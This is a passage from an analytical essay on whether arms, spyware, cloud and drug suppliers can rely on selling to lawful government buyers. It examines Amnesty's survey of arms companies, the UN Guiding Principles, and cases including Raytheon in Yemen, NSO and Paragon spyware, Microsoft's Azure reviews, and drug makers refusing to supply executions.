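Fourteen companies never replied, including Boeing, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and the Russian exporter Rosoboronexport. The eight that did were Airbus, BAE Systems, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Rolls-Royce, Saab and Thales. According to Amnesty, none of them tried to answer the 12 questions or gave an example of its human rights policy affecting a sale. Most sent short statements about their values and the laws they follow, and Raytheon referred to a letter it had written the year before.

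In November Amnesty asked the eight companies a narrower question. Would they stop supplying an army that kept using their equipment for serious abuses despite every attempt to change its behavior, even if the government still allowed the sales? Amnesty also asked whether they had ever done so. Saab, Thales and BAE replied. In the passages Amnesty quotes, none of them said yes or no or gave an example.

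Amnesty, an advocacy group, surveyed what companies said and acknowledges that it could not measure how well their policies worked in practice. The companies had reasons to say little. Their contracts are often confidential, and Amnesty had intervened in a court case over British arms exports to Saudi Arabia in which BAE and Raytheon were interested parties. Any careful lawyer would have advised those two to keep their answers short. So a company's silence is weak evidence that it never turns down a sale for human rights reasons. The replies are better evidence of which arguments the companies were willing to rely on in public.

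### "Legitimate governments"

BAE came closest to stating the legitimate-customer defense outright when it told Amnesty, "We trade with legitimate governments and comply fully with all applicable defence export controls." "Legitimate" here seems to mean legally recognized, since BAE said nothing in that sentence about how the governments behave. That definition excludes rebels and criminal gangs but hardly any state that could buy fighter jets.

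The claim to comply fully is easier to check. In August 2026 BAE's American arm agreed to pay a $36 million penalty over 104 violations of US export rules. Overton (2026), in *BAE Systems fined $36m over 104 US arms export violations*, reports that they included unauthorized transfers of sensitive military data to China. The case shows that a large exporter with a compliance department can still fail to comply, which is supposed to be the simplest part of the defense. It doesn't show that BAE broke any rule in its sales to Saudi Arabia, which were the sales that concerned Amnesty.

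In 2016, BAE's chairman, Roger Carr, told activist shareholders, "We are not here to judge the way that other governments work," and said BAE would stop supplying Saudi Arabia when the British government told it to. In 2019, he told shareholders that the government was responsible for investigating how the Saudi-led coalition was using BAE's products in Yemen.

Rolls-Royce, which makes engines for military aircraft, gave a similar answer when the New Statesman asked about exports to the Philippines. A spokesperson said that "it is a function of Governments – not of individual companies" to decide which markets are acceptable. BAE combined this "government approved it" excuse with an appeal to the customer's standing, so it is hard to tell whether that standing mattered to BAE's answer.

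The industry's executives don't always leave these decisions to governments, however. After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany halted its arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Amnesty quotes Airbus's chief executive, Tom Enders, accusing Germany of "a kind of moral superelevation", and Leonardo's chief executive, Alessandro Profumo, also criticized the suspension. Their grievance was real, because the suspension held up German parts for aircraft that other governments were willing to export. Companies are entitled to disagree with a government, but an industry that publicly argues against restrictions has opinions about which customers are acceptable, so it can't easily claim that such judgments should be left to governments.

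### Export law and blacklists

Several companies answered mainly by citing the law. Raytheon said its sales of guided bombs to Saudi Arabia "remain in compliance with U.S. law". Airbus said it monitored sanctions imposed by the UN, the EU, Britain and the United States. Thales stressed the "paramount importance of export control laws", which it called extremely strict.

Leonardo, a partly state-owned Italian company, gave more detail about its checks. Before a sale in what it calls a sensitive country, it looks at the customer's type of organization, owners and reputation, and whether the customer appears on "black lists". Governments, the UN and the World Bank compile these lists, and an outside data company helps Leonardo search them. This fairly thorough know-your-customer check is useful against diversion because it could expose a front company that plans to pass missiles on to a country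 under embargo.

Customer screening is much less useful against misuse. The air force of a country at war may have a known owner, appear on no blacklist, and pay for its bombs through the finance ministry without bribing anyone. It would pass all these checks whether its pilots took great care to avoid hospitals or none at all.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
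| Sanctions lists | Whether a government or international body has barred the buyer | What a buyer not on the list will do |
| Ownership | Whether a front company is hiding the real buyer | What the real buyer will do |
| Bribery | Whether someone is paying to win the contract | How the buyer will use goods bought honestly |
| Record of use | How the buyer has used similar weapons before | Whether the buyer will change |

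Only the last check covers the customer's conduct. Amnesty wants companies to examine a customer's human rights record, how well it trains its forces, and what happens to soldiers who break the rules. These are also imperfect predictors, but an air force that has hit several hospitals without investigating any of the strikes is plainly a worse risk than one that has never hit a hospital.

Checking a blacklist also adds little independent judgment about a buyer, because the list reflects what governments have already decided. A government usually sanctions a buyer only after judging the buyer's conduct bad enough, and it may hold back to protect an alliance.

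Leonardo's own list of sensitive countries included Yemen but not Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, the two countries leading the coalition that was bombing Yemen. Amnesty asked why and had received no answer by the time it finished its report. The omission may have an innocent explanation, such as that the list tracks embargoes and sanctions, but such a list wouldn't identify the customers most likely to misuse a weapon.

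### What the fight against bribery shows

Arms companies can do much more than search a list when the law gives them a reason to. After governments passed stricter laws against bribery, the large companies began vetting their agents, writing standards of honesty into contracts and auditing agents' performance. They often limit these contracts to about two years, so that they have to repeat the checks even if the work will take longer. Lockheed Martin has said it would rather "walk away from business" than risk breaking anti-corruption laws.

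Amnesty argues that companies could adapt their anti-bribery checks to human rights. Those checks do show that companies have the staff and procedures to investigate business partners. But a sales agent who wants a commission has to accept an audit, while an air force is unlikely to show a foreign company its target lists. Bribery laws also punish the company itself, which gives it a legal reason as well as a moral one to walk away from a corrupt deal.

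The comparison therefore supports a modest demand better than an ambitious one. A company may not be able to check how its weapons are used in a war, but it can study the customer's published record, without the customer's permission, before signing a contract and again before renewing it.

### "No control at all"

In response to the follow-up questions, Thales, France's largest arms company, said it has "no control at all" over how a customer uses a product after delivery. It said it can't recall the product or disable it remotely, and that any attempt to interfere would be "an unacceptable breach of sovereignty".

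Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, said that arms exports create long relationships in which the seller and the buyer depend on each other. It said this creates a risk of misuse but also gives the seller leverage to influence the customer "in a positive direction". It did not say when it had used that leverage.

Both companies could be right about some goods. A rifle cartridge works without further help from its manufacturer, but a fighter jet needs spare parts, upgrades and trained technicians for decades. In 2007 Britain signed a £4.43 billion deal with Saudi Arabia, with BAE as lead contractor, that covered 72 Typhoon jets as well as training, spare parts and technical support. By 2017 BAE's Saudi subsidiary had 6,100 staff. A seller that closely involved can't stop a particular airstrike, but it has far more influence than a cartridge maker.

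Some arms companies say they don't know enough to judge end use. In *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry*, Baydas (2025), who directs a program at the American Bar Association's Center for Human Rights, replies that companies that train a customer's forces and maintain their equipment learn a good deal about how those forces operate. They can also write contracts that require the customer to cooperate with inquiries. This is a good but partial answer, because a mechanic who sees a jet return without its bombs still doesn't know what they hit. To find out, the company would need reports from journalists, UN investigators and groups like Amnesty, which it can read as easily as anyone else.

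In Amnesty International's summary of the inquiry, *Arms companies failing to address human rights risks*, Amnesty arms researcher Patrick Wilcken says that the claim to have no control "doesn't stand up, legally or ethically". He overstates the legal case, since suppliers have often won in court when they could not control what a buyer did. His ethical objection is more convincing, because Thales's answer covers only products it has already delivered, and the company can still decide whether to send the next shipment. Amnesty reports that more than 50 healthcare companies facing a similar problem have acted to keep their products out of executions, for example by cutting off wholesalers that resell to prisons.

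Amnesty traced a bomb fragment from an airstrike in Yemen to Raytheon's Arizona factory and asked what the company had done to investigate. Raytheon answered that, because of legal constraints and customer relations, it "does not provide information on our products, customers or operational issues". It may well have had a duty of confidentiality. But outsiders then can't tell whether it investigated carefully or did nothing, so Raytheon can't expect much credit for any investigation it carried out.

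### What the companies said about the findings

Before publishing, Amnesty sent the main companies a summary of its findings. Airbus, BAE, Leonardo, Rolls-Royce and Thales responded. Airbus corrected the description of its revenues and products, then repeated its original statement almost word for word. Thales, Leonardo and BAE raised more substantial objections.

Thales said the conclusions ignored how the law works. French companies may not export defence technology unless the government makes an exception, so every export sale has passed a government review that most industries never face.

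Leonardo called the criticism "not completely fair". It said that it had used an international guideline on social responsibility to identify its three main areas of human rights risk, one of which was the sale and distribution of its products. It also said that some of its checks went beyond what the law required. Amnesty had given it little credit for these, but most of the extra checks it described were further tests of the buyer's status.

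BAE objected most strongly, calling the claim that it was outsourcing its responsibility to governments "both false and misleading". In its view, governments make the laws, companies obey them, and governments have kept the final decision on arms exports. BAE also cited its own Product Trading Policy, which requires employees to consider whether the product's end use can "reasonably be expected to violate civil liberties or human rights", and whether the customer might divert it. Riskier sales need approval from senior managers, up to the chief executive if necessary.

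This is a real test of end use, and critics who say that arms companies ask only who the buyer is should acknowledge it. Saab also told Amnesty that it weighs human rights when it assesses a new market, and Lockheed Martin said that it considers a product's intended use.

But BAE's policy is hard to reconcile with Carr's remark to shareholders. An employee can't predict whether a foreign police force will violate civil liberties without judging how another government works. And when Amnesty raised Saudi Arabia, which accounted for 16% of BAE's sales in 2017, the company replied that its activities there were "subject to UK government approval and oversight" and did not say what its own assessment had found.

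The letters don't show whether BAE applied the policy to Saudi Arabia and concluded that the sales were acceptable, or treated the government's approval as enough. Amnesty therefore went too far in concluding from them that BAE was failing to assess human rights risks adequately. But the letters do show that BAE wouldn't explain how its policy applied to one of its most important and controversial customers, where an explanation would have been most useful.

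### The standard behind the questions

Whether a company owes the public such an explanation depends on the standard it has to meet. The critics rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed in 2011. Under Principle 11, which Baydas quotes, companies' responsibility to respect human rights "exists independently of states' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations. By this standard, a government licence does not absolve the company that holds it.

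Under Principle 13, a company can be involved in harm in three ways. It can cause the harm itself, as a factory does when it poisons a river. It can contribute to harm that someone else causes. Or its products can be "directly linked" to the harm through a business relationship, even if the company did not contribute to it. The principle is that a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm. If it is only linked to the harm, it should still try to prevent or reduce it, usually by putting pressure on the customer.

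Suppose a company sells engines to an air force with a good record, which then bombs a market. The company is probably only linked to that attack. If the air force bombs markets every month and the company keeps replacing its engines, the company looks much more like a contributor. Amnesty argues that suppliers can become contributors through long inaction, and that contributors should help compensate the victims. The principles don't specify how many attacks make a supplier a contributor, which makes it hard for a company to know where it stands. But the distinction doesn't depend on whether the air force belongs to a recognized government.

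In August 2022 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of experts, applied the principles to the arms trade in a note, *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*. It found that most arms companies still weren't examining the harm their products might do in customers' hands, although some checked their own factories and suppliers for abuses such as forced labor. The group recommended that companies do due diligence on every sale, look harder when the customer is at war, and publish information about the risks they find. The American Bar Association's Center for Human Rights issued a practical guide the same year, which adds that companies should monitor end use after delivery.

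Companies can fairly reply that none of this binds them, and that legislators have sometimes agreed. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that requires large companies to carry out human rights due diligence. Baydas describes it as excluding the arms sector. Mieszkowska, in *The Misplaced Exceptionality of the Arms Industry*, reads the exemption more narrowly, as covering the distribution, transport, storage and disposal of weapons once a government has authorized the export. On this reading, an arms company must still look for child labor among its suppliers, but the exemption removes much of its duty to consider what happens after a sale, which is the part that matters most for end use.

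The companies also worry that if they refuse a sale on human rights grounds, a less scrupulous rival may take the contract. Baydas answers that due diligence reduces legal risk and attracts investors and employees who care about ethics. That may be true over the long run, but it won't help a company that has just lost a billion-dollar order. A law that applied to all exporters would be a better solution, at least among the countries that adopted it, and the bribery laws suggest it could work.

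### Newer policies

Some companies now say more about human rights than they did in 2018. RTX, which Raytheon became part of in 2020, has an internal Human Rights Council that helps its businesses assess sales with heightened risks. This is closer to what Amnesty was asking for than anything in Raytheon's earlier reply. L3Harris, an American defense contractor, says its most serious human rights risks come from customers, but its policy provides for ending relationships only with suppliers.

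Gun manufacturers have changed less. Mieszkowska found that only two of the 15 largest had published a human rights policy. One was the American company Ruger, which says that local governments have the primary responsibility for protecting their citizens' rights. Rolls-Royce gave a similar answer in 2018, but Ruger leaves the matter to the government of the country where the guns end up.

The German company Heckler & Koch went further after a scandal over illegal sales to Mexico, which ended in convictions. It now supplies only EU and NATO countries and those it considers equivalent to NATO members. Mieszkowska notes that it still had its best financial year ever in 2022. That is some evidence that a company can afford to be selective, but 2022 was an unusually good year to sell only to these countries, because Russia invaded Ukraine and European governments rushed to rearm. The new rule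 is still a test of buyer status, though a much stricter one than "legitimate governments".

### Arms for Ukraine and Israel

Saab told Amnesty in 2018 that countries "have a right and an obligation to protect their citizens and borders". That fits Ukraine very well, because Russia invaded it and its government could not have defended its people without foreign weapons. Israel can appeal to the same right, particularly since Hamas attacked it in October 2023. But a right to self-defense doesn't settle how a country may fight. A country defending itself might shoot down incoming missiles with interceptors and also drop bombs on a crowded neighborhood, so a company that relies on Saab's principle still has to ask what the customer will do with each weapon.

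Britain's decisions about Israel also complicate Carr's answer that BAE would stop when the government told it to. In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 export licences for Israel. According to the American Society of International Law, the government did so because it had determined that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war, and therefore saw a clear risk that Israel would use British equipment in serious violations.

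But the government made an exception for parts of the F-35 fighter jet, unless companies sent them directly to Israel. British companies make about 15% of each F-35 by value, and FlightGlobal reports that BAE builds the rear fuselage of every one. Many British parts go into a global pool that Israel can draw on. The government said it couldn't cut Israel off without disrupting the whole program, including its role in NATO and British support for Ukraine.

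Campaigners challenged the exception for F-35 parts in the High Court and lost in June 2025. The judges said they lacked the constitutional authority to intervene (BBC, *UK F-35 parts exports to Israel are lawful, High Court rules*). By September 2026, Britain had refused more than 50 further export licence applications, while F-35 parts remained largely exempt (Eichner, 2026, *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens*).

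A British company that makes F-35 parts can truthfully say that its government permits the exports, but not that its government found Israel unlikely to misuse them. The government found the opposite and allowed the exports for other reasons, which may be good ones. A parts maker also has little power to keep a component out of Israeli jets once it enters the program's shared pool of parts. But these arguments concern the value of the F-35 program and the limits of a supplier's leverage, and they would be just as strong if nobody regarded the Israeli government as a reputable customer.

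## What vetted buyers did, and how suppliers responded

We know in detail what happened after a sale to a government buyer in only a few cases, usually because someone found a bomb fragment in a ruin or spyware on a journalist's phone. Four of the best-documented cases concern bombs for the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen, spyware for police and intelligence agencies, cloud computing for an Israeli intelligence unit, and anesthetics for American prisons. All the buyers were lawful government bodies.

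These cases can't show how often vetted buyers cause harm. Journalists and campaigners investigate a sale when something seems to have gone wrong, and nobody has counted the sales that did no harm. Suppose a spyware company has 50 customers and reporters expose 5 of them. The other 45 might be using the product responsibly, or they might be better at hiding abuse. Police who use spyware to catch a kidnapper also have good reason not to explain how they did it. So the cases can refute the claim that a lawful buyer guarantees lawful use, but they can't rule out that vetting prevents most abuse. They are better evidence about suppliers, because they show what some suppliers could learn about a customer and what those suppliers did next.

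### A bomb fin from Warzan

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates began bombing Yemen, where the Houthi movement had driven the recognized government out of the capital. Both countries were established customers of American and British arms companies, which had export approval for their sales. Amnesty International reports that the US government authorized the sale of 2,800 guided bombs to Saudi Arabia in 2015.

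On June 28, 2019, a coalition airstrike hit a home in the village of Warzan, in Ta'iz governorate. It killed six civilians, three of them children, according to Amnesty International's *Yemen* (2019). Investigators had a piece of the bomb, and Citizen Evidence Lab's *The Usual Suspects* (2019) explains how they worked out who had made it:

1. The piece was a grey fin with an orange stripe, which identified it as part of a GBU-12, a 500-pound laser-guided bomb. These fins often survive the explosion.
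2. Two American companies, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, make the GBU-12. Each marks its parts with its own government contractor code, but little of the lettering on this fin was still legible.
3. The investigators compared it with fins from other strikes in Yemen. The part number on Raytheon's was 837760-4, and the number on Lockheed Martin's was 147214.
4. The fin from Warzan had the digits "37760" in the right place, so Raytheon had made the bomb.

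This is good evidence of who made the bomb, but it doesn't show when Raytheon shipped it, and the coalition might have stored it for years. It also doesn't explain why the coalition hit the house. A laser-guided bomb normally goes where someone points the laser, so a stray hit is less likely than with an unguided bomb, but the crew could have had bad intelligence or a faulty weapon.

By 2019 Raytheon had reason to worry about how the coalition was using its bombs. In August 2017 the coalition hit houses in Faj Attan, a residential area of Sana'a, at about two in the morning. The strike killed Ali al-Raymi's brother, sister-in-law and five nieces and nephews, and the family's only survivor was a five-year-old niece. Amnesty International identified an American guidance component in the wreckage. In December 2016 the Obama administration had already halted a planned sale of Raytheon guidance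 kits to Saudi Arabia because of civilian deaths in Yemen, although the Trump administration revived it the next year.

More evidence came out in the months before the Warzan strike. Briggs (2019), in *Raytheon's smart bombs linked to more alleged war crimes in Yemen*, reported that the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights had investigated 27 coalition attacks that it considered unlawful. The attacks killed or injured nearly 1,000 civilians, and some of the bombs were probably partly made in Scotland. On June 20, 2019, eight days before the strike, Britain's Court of Appeal ruled that the British government had acted unlawfully by licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without assessing whether the coalition had broken the laws of war. The ruling applied only to British licences, and Britain resumed licensing in 2020 after concluding that any violations had been isolated incidents.

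The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says the coalition carried out tens of thousands of airstrikes. The 27 that Mwatana documented are a tiny, deliberately chosen fraction of them. But two groups of UN experts also concluded that some coalition strikes were indiscriminate and might be war crimes, so a supplier could see that its customer had a serious problem without knowing the exact proportion of such strikes.

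A defender of the sales could argue that if the coalition was going to bomb Yemen anyway, guided bombs would save lives by hitting what they were aimed at. This is a good argument when the customer picks its targets carefully, but a much weaker one when it picks the wrong targets, because a more accurate bomb hits those more reliably too. Raytheon could have known which kind of customer it had only by studying the record of earlier strikes.

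Raytheon has not said whether it did. In its reply to Amnesty International, it refused to discuss its products or customers and pointed out that exports go through "a multifaceted review" by the State Department, the Defense Department and Congress. In early 2021 President Biden announced an end to American support for offensive operations in Yemen, including related arms sales. Raytheon took an order worth about $500 million out of its forecasts because it no longer expected the government to grant a licence.

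In January 2022 a coalition strike on a detention center killed scores of people. Amnesty International's *Yemen* (2022) identified the bomb from photographs as another Raytheon GBU-12. Raytheon may well have shipped it before the policy changed, and an arms maker that waits for its government to act can't recall bombs already delivered.

### Whom Pegasus was used against

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone and let its operator read messages or listen through the microphone. NSO has long said that it sells Pegasus only to vetted government agencies, for use against terrorists and serious criminals. Israel's defense ministry also licenses NSO's exports.

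Evidence of other uses appeared early. In August 2016 researchers at the University of Toronto found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, with Pegasus. In 2017 they reported attempts against Mexican journalists and campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. There was no apparent reason to consider the tax campaigners a terrorist threat.

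Then, in 2019, WhatsApp discovered that NSO had used its messaging service to reach about 1,400 phones, and sued. *NSO permanently barred from targeting WhatsApp users with Pegasus spyware* (Goodin, 2025) reports that, according to the lawsuit, many of these phones belonged to lawyers, journalists, human rights activists, dissidents and diplomats. The Toronto researchers helped WhatsApp identify the victims and counted more than 100 journalists and human rights defenders among them, at least 7% of the total. Some or even all of the other targets may have been dangerous criminals, but customers who aimed that share of their attacks at journalists and activists were not using the product as NSO described.

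NSO argued that its customers chose the targets and that it had little idea who the targets were. According to documents unsealed in the WhatsApp case in November 2024, however, a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps. NSO also said that it had disconnected ten customers for abusing Pegasus. To its credit, this means the company sometimes gave up revenue over misuse. But it also means that NSO could investigate a government customer and cut it off after delivery, a power Thales told Amnesty it lacked over its own weapons.

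### The WhatsApp judgment and what it decided

NSO first tried to stop WhatsApp's lawsuit by claiming immunity as an agent of foreign governments. A federal appeals court called this an "easy case" and rejected the claim, according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm's Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021). Licensing Pegasus to governments and giving them technical support did not entitle NSO to their immunity, just as Tesch's contracts with the SS did not protect him.

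In late 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO was liable. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) explains that WhatsApp's claims rested on US and California computer-crime law and on its own terms of service. In 2025 a jury awarded $167.3 million in punitive damages and a much smaller sum for WhatsApp's losses. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that Hamilton later cut the punitive damages to $4 million. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190, which is about $3,200 for each phone.

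The more serious penalty was a permanent ban on using WhatsApp to target people. Hamilton issued it in October 2025, although NSO had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*). She refused to suspend it while NSO appealed because she did not think NSO had made a strong case that it would win (MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction* (2025)).

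In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking the ban and said it would ask the court to hold the company in contempt, according to Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026). A security engineer at WhatsApp's parent company, Meta, had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how the engineer had found them, because it feared helping spyware companies hide. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton denied the request in October because WhatsApp had not offered "clear and convincing evidence". She did not find that NSO had obeyed the ban. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Access Now, told Smalley that requiring companies to disclose such details would let the whole industry escape punishment.

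Hamilton held NSO liable for what it had done to WhatsApp. WhatsApp's main claims didn't depend on who the 1,400 targets were, so the judgment doesn't establish that a supplier is responsible for whom its customers spy on. The US government came closer to judging the sales themselves in November 2021, when it put NSO on a trade blacklist for supplying spyware that foreign governments had used against journalists, activists and others. NSO had failed a check on its own standing because of what its vetted customers did.

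### Paragon, which sold to democracies

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli spyware company, presented itself as the careful alternative to NSO. It said it sold only to a select group of democracies and that its terms forbade customers to target journalists and members of civil society. Italy easily met the first condition, as a member of the EU and NATO with independent courts and a parliamentary committee that oversees its intelligence services.

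In January 2025 WhatsApp announced that someone had used Paragon's spyware, Graphite, to target about 90 people, including journalists. The people it notified included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia, who worked for a group that rescues migrants at sea. Within about a week, newspapers reported that Paragon had cut off its Italian customers.

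That June, Italy's parliamentary committee reported that the intelligence services had put Casarini and Caccia under surveillance, with legal authorization, as part of an inquiry into irregular migration. It found no evidence that the services had targeted Cancellato. Paragon replied that it had offered Italy a way to check whether anyone had used its system against him, and had ended the contract when Italy refused. Italian officials said instead that the two sides had agreed to end it. A few days later, the Toronto researchers reported forensic evidence that Graphite had infected the phone of Ciro Pellegrino, another Fanpage journalist. They did not establish which customer was responsible.

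Choosing democratic customers probably reduces abuse, and it made the abuse in Italy easier to investigate, since few authoritarian governments would let a parliamentary committee question their spies. But if the committee was right, the Italian services followed Italian law and still used the product on Casarini and Caccia, the kind of people Paragon said its customers must leave alone. Since a customer can break a supplier's rules without breaking the law, the supplier has to decide whether those rules require anything beyond obeying the law.

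Paragon acted faster than Raytheon or NSO, and if its account is right, it stopped supplying the customer because the customer refused to cooperate. That is a sensible rule when only the customer can settle whether it misused the product. But Paragon seems to have acted only after WhatsApp had warned the victims. It had not prevented the surveillance by choosing its customers, or discovered it through its terms of service.

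### Microsoft's first review

The Israel Ministry of Defense was a regular Microsoft customer, buying software as well as storage and AI services on the company's cloud platform, Azure. In early 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military was using Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence gathered through mass surveillance. The AP also reported, in a story carried by Fortune, that the military's use of commercial AI products had risen almost 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

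Microsoft (2025) announced the result of its first review in May. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that the review couldn't cover what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds, because it could not see either.

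On August 6, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their sources were leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit, sometimes daily, on a separate area of Azure designed for it. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, enough for about 200 million hours of audio, but outsiders could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

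Several intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Others said the army had used it to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza, and to find excuses for arresting people in the West Bank when it had no good reason to. These accounts could all be true, since a recording of nearly everyone's calls will contain some real plots and much that an officer could use against innocent people.

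Microsoft said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that the company had never known about the surveillance of civilians. One intelligence source thought executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could have guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The documents about the 2021 meeting did not mention Palestinians. What senior managers knew is therefore uncertain, but Microsoft clearly knew that an eavesdropping agency wanted to store an enormous amount of data.

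### What Microsoft could see, and what it did

The Guardian's report led Microsoft to hire the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain services for a unit within the ministry, but it continued to sell the ministry other software and cloud services, including AI translation.

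The investigators got this far without opening any of the customer's files:

| Information | Did the second review examine it? |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft's accounts, emails and internal documents | Yes |
| How much storage and AI the ministry used, and where | Yes, from Microsoft's own business records |
| The contents of the ministry's files | No, because Microsoft's privacy commitments ruled it out |
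| What the ministry did on its own servers or other clouds | No, because Microsoft could not see it |

Microsoft's restraint about the files is reasonable. A hospital that stores patient records on Azure wouldn't want Microsoft to read them whenever a newspaper makes an accusation. But in May Microsoft already had most of the evidence the investigators relied on. It may not have known where to look until the Guardian made a specific allegation, and Smith acknowledged that the paper's sources had information Microsoft couldn't get. Microsoft also seems to have asked a narrower question at first. Its May statement mostly addressed whether anyone had used its products to target or harm people, while the second review was about mass surveillance.

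Microsoft's own staff may have been part of the problem. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left the company after an inquiry into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Azure, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left. If the allegation is true, the subsidiary knew things about the ministry's use of Azure that headquarters did not.

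Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was within the rules. It does not report the ministry's reply. Microsoft could not prove a breach directly because it had not read the files, so it acted on the evidence it had and let the customer answer. The presumptive version of the legitimate-customer defense should work this way once contrary evidence appears.

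The company also promised stricter reviews before signing national-security contracts, further reviews when circumstances change, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) notes that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) had called the September decision an important first step but wanted Microsoft to review all its business with the Israeli authorities. In May 2026 the American digital-rights group EFF joined Amnesty and others in asking the company to publish its findings. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that shareholders rejected a proposal in December 2025 for an assessment of how well Microsoft's human rights checks worked.

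It isn't clear that the decision protected any Palestinians, because Microsoft could end its own part in the surveillance but probably not the surveillance itself. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's August report, weeks before Microsoft disabled anything. Sources quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Globes reports that Israeli defense units have since moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google, whose contracts are believed to make it hard for them to stop serving the Israeli government.

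### Drug makers that turned away prisons

American drug companies went further than Microsoft by refusing to supply law-abiding customers for a purpose the law expressly allowed. Many US states execute prisoners by lethal injection, which requires drugs. A prison that orders an anesthetic for an execution uses it for that purpose, so the dispute is about ordinary use. Some people think executions are just and don't consider them a harm, but the manufacturers didn't have to settle that question to decide against selling medicines for killing people.

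Hospira, the only American maker of the anesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it in January 2011. It had planned to make the drug in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted an assurance that none would be used in executions, which Hospira said it could not give. Several states switched to pentobarbital, a sedative that the Danish company Lundbeck sold as a treatment for epilepsy.

Lundbeck first wrote to the states and asked them to stop. When that failed, it changed the way it sold the drug in July 2011:

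1. It stopped selling through ordinary wholesalers and used a specialty pharmacy that shipped directly to the buyer.
2. It reviewed every order before shipment and refused those from prisons in states that were carrying out lethal injections.
3. Buyers had to sign a statement that the drug was for their own use and that they would not pass it on without Lundbeck's permission.

The system restricted prisons' access to the drug without cutting off hospitals, and it covered diversion as well as direct sales. It did not retrieve stock that prisons already held. When Lundbeck sold the drug to another company a few months later, it required the buyer to keep the restrictions.

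Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, adopted similar controls for seven drugs in May 2016. It sold them only to distributors that agreed not to supply prisons for executions, and it required government buyers to certify that they would use the drugs only for patients. By then, every manufacturer with US approval to make a drug likely to be used in executions had blocked sales for that purpose.

### How well the refusal worked

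The controls sometimes failed because a distributor made a mistake or a state found a way around them. In 2012 a distributor sent Missouri's prisons a carton of the anesthetic propofol, against the instructions of the drug's German manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi. American doctors used propofol about 50 million times a year, and most of it came from Europe. If Missouri had used it in an execution, the EU might have restricted exports, which could have hurt a great many patients. The distributor begged for the carton back. Missouri kept it for almost a year before returning it in October 2013, and its governor postponed an execution.

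In 2017 the distributor McKesson said that Arkansas's prison department had misled it into supplying a Pfizer drug. McKesson refunded the money, but Arkansas kept the drug and executed four men that April. In Nevada, the manufacturer Alvogen accused the state of obtaining its sedative by deception, and in July 2018 a judge stopped the state from using it in an execution planned for that day.

States also found other suppliers. Texas, Missouri and Georgia bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and kept the suppliers' names secret through laws or rules. The federal government also obtained pentobarbital and executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021. Nationally, executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, but juries were also imposing fewer death sentences, and courts blocked some executions for other reasons. In 2025 there were more than 40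 again. The manufacturers delayed many executions and probably prevented some, but they were far from ending them.

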